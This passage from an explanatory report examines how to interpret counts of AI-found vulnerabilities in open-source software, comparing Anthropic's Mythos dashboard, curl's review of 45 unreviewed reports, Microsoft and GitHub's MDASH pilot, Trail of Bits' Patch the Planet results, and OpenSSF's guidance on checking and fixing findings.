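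The single finding is therefore poor evidence that curl was nearly free of flaws. It is also weak evidence about how Mythos compares with other models, because it came from one scan, whereas AISLE's engineers had worked on curl for about a year by the time their total reached 35 published vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026, *A curl audit by Aisle*). Firefox's 271 is also a count of flaws found, and neither number gives Mythos's recall.

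### How many of Anthropic's findings are real?

Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws that Mythos and other Claude models find in open-source software. A "candidate" is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability, before anyone has checked it. Six outside security firms then try to reproduce some of the candidates, judge whether each is real and how serious it is, and write reports for the maintainers.

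| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, far above the precision in most of the tests on whole projects. But they had reviewed only about one candidate in six, so the share of all candidates that are real could be anywhere from 16%, if none of the others are real, to 99%, if all of them are.

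The definition of "real" is also broad, since it includes flaws that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because an attacker could not normally reach the faulty code. Anthropic describes the number of patches as a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

Three totals on Anthropic's dashboard, including the number of findings reported to maintainers, fell from October to November. *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many reported findings had turned out to duplicate others from the same programme, and that Anthropic had also withdrawn some.

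Candidate vulnerabilities are being found faster than they are reviewed. When Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) appeared on 8 October, the programme had just over 29,000 candidates and had reviewed about 6,000. Less than a month later, it had roughly 8,000 to 9,000 more candidates but had reviewed only a few hundred more.

Patching is slower still, although it has sped up. On 22 May, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) passed on to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By November the share was 12%. Some of the remaining reports were only days old, so these figures don't show what share maintainers will eventually fix.

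### Forty-five unreviewed reports to curl

The October announcement introduced OSS Scanner, a free service that sends a model's findings to maintainers without human review. Projects have to apply. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the service is meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

curl joined at the end of October. On 5 November it received an email announcing 45 vulnerabilities, along with 23 ordinary bugs that the team had not yet examined when Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, described the experience. For the 45 claimed vulnerabilities, the maintainers reached these verdicts:

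| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The completely wrong report had the problem backwards. Its suggested change would have introduced the very vulnerability it warned about.

Only 11% of the 45 curl reports described a vulnerability, but 91% (41) identified something that needed fixing. The 91% figure is closer in meaning to the 94.2% from Anthropic's outside firms, which also counted real bugs that a project may decide not to treat as security problems. Much of the gap between 94.2% and 11% comes from what each reviewer counted, so it doesn't show that the model did far worse on curl.

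curl's standard had also become stricter. The project had recently begun to reject claims about sequences of commands that nobody is likely to use. Stenberg writes that the 11% was below the average for reports in 2026, while the share of ordinary bugs, 80%, was far above the usual 43%. The model had rated 44 of its findings as low severity and one as medium, so it did not exaggerate how serious they were. Its main mistake was to call them vulnerabilities at all.

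Many reports came with a proposed patch. A few were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the fix. Eleven of the 41 problems were still open when Stenberg wrote about them, and he was considering whether curl should stay in the programme if the findings remained so minor.

### Filtering thousands of findings down to 99

In a pilot called Codename MDASH, GitHub and its owner Microsoft had people do much more work on the model's findings before sending them to maintainers. Wolf and Cochran (2026) report in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that the team reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects.

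A Taiwanese news article, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), describes the steps in a Microsoft and GitHub trial of suggested fixes. Microsoft's MAI Cyber model scanned the code, and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked by hand that each remaining problem was real and worked out how to fix it. They spent about two days on each project. The projects included ImageMagick, an image-processing program, and Netty, a library for network software.

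By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached an official release. The other 41 were in the projects' code but not yet available to people who install only official releases.

The team cut thousands of raw findings to 99 partly by removing repeated reports of the same flaw, so the drop doesn't mean that nearly all the raw findings were false. It does suggest that the scanner's unfiltered output would have heavily burdened the six projects. Maintainers fixed a much larger share of these reports than of those from Anthropic's programme. The checks and suggested fixes probably helped, but all six projects also receive support from a GitHub security fund, and an average project may have less time to respond.

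### Patch the Planet's pull requests

OpenAI supports the Patch the Planet programme through its Daybreak security initiative. In the programme's first week, Trail of Bits engineers used models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber on 19 projects and worked with the maintainers on fixes. They submitted 64 pull requests (proposed code changes), and maintainers had accepted 37 by the time the firm published its results. The engineers also filed 51 public issues, 19 of which were already closed with a fix.

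Neither number is a count of vulnerabilities, because some pull requests added new features, automatic security scans or better tests. Trail of Bits suggests that its best contributions may not have been bug fixes. The public totals also leave out flaws that the engineers reported privately. In one such case, the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web software, wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours.

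By late October the programme covered 70 codebases and had reported 2,036 "potential bugs". Trail of Bits divides them as follows:

- Maintainers had merged fixes for 466 (23%).
- Another 213 (10%) had a proposed fix awaiting a decision.
- The remaining 1,357 (67%) carry the label "reported + confirmed".

The three groups add up to exactly 2,036, so the label in the last line seems to cover every report without a fix, whether or not anyone has confirmed it. The total also includes reports that reviewers closed without accepting them. The last line therefore doesn't seem to show a confirmation rate of 67%.

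The total depends on how the engineers split up related problems. For example, three entries for Scapy, a tool for analysing network traffic, have nearly identical titles about a short login message that interrupts a recording. They may be separate mistakes in the code or different ways to reach the same one.

### What can these counts show?

A fix that a maintainer has accepted is the strongest evidence that a reported problem is real, because maintainers have little reason to change working code for an imaginary one. By that measure, the programmes have led to well over a thousand improvements in widely used software. But an accepted fix doesn't prove that the bug was a security risk, as curl's 36 ordinary bugs show.

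Some caution is warranted because the sponsors, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, sell the models that their programmes demonstrate, and they choose which projects to scan and which totals to publish. Microsoft also announced a new version of MAI Cyber together with the MDASH results. Stenberg's account is useful partly because curl's maintainers made the decisions and anyone can read their discussion of each report.

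A high confirmation rate may also depend on which findings people checked first. Suppose a model produces 1,000 candidates, and 200 of them come with an input that crashes the program. Reviewers start with those 200 and confirm 190, or 95%. If only 240 of the other 800 are real, the rate for the whole list is 43%. Anthropic prioritizes high- and critical-severity findings. These may be easier or harder to confirm than the rest, so the direction of any bias in its 94.2% rate is unknown.

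Recall is unknown in any search of a real project, but later discoveries can still show that a scan missed something, as they did for curl. If a scan finds nothing, the code might be safe, the model might be weak or the search might have been too short.

### Why checking and fixing now take most of the time

A maintainer of ImageMagick told the organisers of the MDASH pilot that reading and understanding one security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour, before any work on a fix. At that rate, reading the 5,087 reports in Anthropic's programme would take about 2,500 to 5,100 hours. One of Netty's maintainers said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck and that repairs depended on maintainers' limited time.

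Trail of Bits also says finding bugs is now the easy part. In one project, GPT-5.5-Cyber set up a collection of fuzzing tests in less than a day. The firm estimates this would have taken an expert two to three weeks. Someone still had to confirm the findings, judge their severity and write patches the maintainers would accept.

Money can relieve some of this pressure. In August 2026, Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, including grants for fixing known flaws, after patching of Glasswing's findings had fallen behind (TNW, 2026). The credits pay for the use of a model, but a maintainer still has to review what it writes.

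curl changed its rules instead. Since 26 October, it has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub, where volunteers can help to assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, admits that attackers will have slightly more time to use these flaws before a fix is released. He accepted the risk because the main maintainers were close to exhaustion. More than 90% of the reports curl had received over the last few years were below high severity, so the change affects most of the work.

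Under its current policy, the curl project asks reporters to explain the problem briefly in their own words and not to paste in long AI-generated text. But AI tools now often supply a working demonstration of the flaw, which used to be one of the hardest parts of writing a report.

Software can do some of the sorting. Trail of Bits considers duplicates the easiest problem, since even simple AI tools can compare a new report with existing ones, especially if both name the affected lines. False alarms and inflated severity ratings are harder. The firm found that models tend to rate everything as critical unless a project tells them what it considers a security problem. Written guidance from the Python cryptography project PyCA greatly reduced false alarms there.

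### The OpenSSF guide's advice

OpenSSF published its guide for developers in October 2026. It recommends that teams start with a short prompt and a reasonably good model instead of waiting for access to the best one. It also covers the work that follows a finding, and several of its recommendations address problems that maintainers and researchers have reported:

- **Separate finding from checking.** One step should list possible flaws and another should test them. OpenSSF warns that an agent doing both at once often talks itself out of real vulnerabilities.
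- **Run the search more than once.** Teams should continue until repeated runs with different methods stop producing anything useful.
- **Review every patch.** Each AI patch needs automated tests and a human reviewer before a project accepts it.
- **Keep the flaw from returning.** Developers should turn each fixed vulnerability into a regression test, a rule for a static analyser or a fuzzing test.

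The second recommendation adds to the workload the others are meant to control, because every extra run can produce more reports to check. A team with few reviewers may do better to fix the flaws it has already confirmed before searching for more. Similarly, according to the guide, finding vulnerabilities doesn't help unless someone fixes them.
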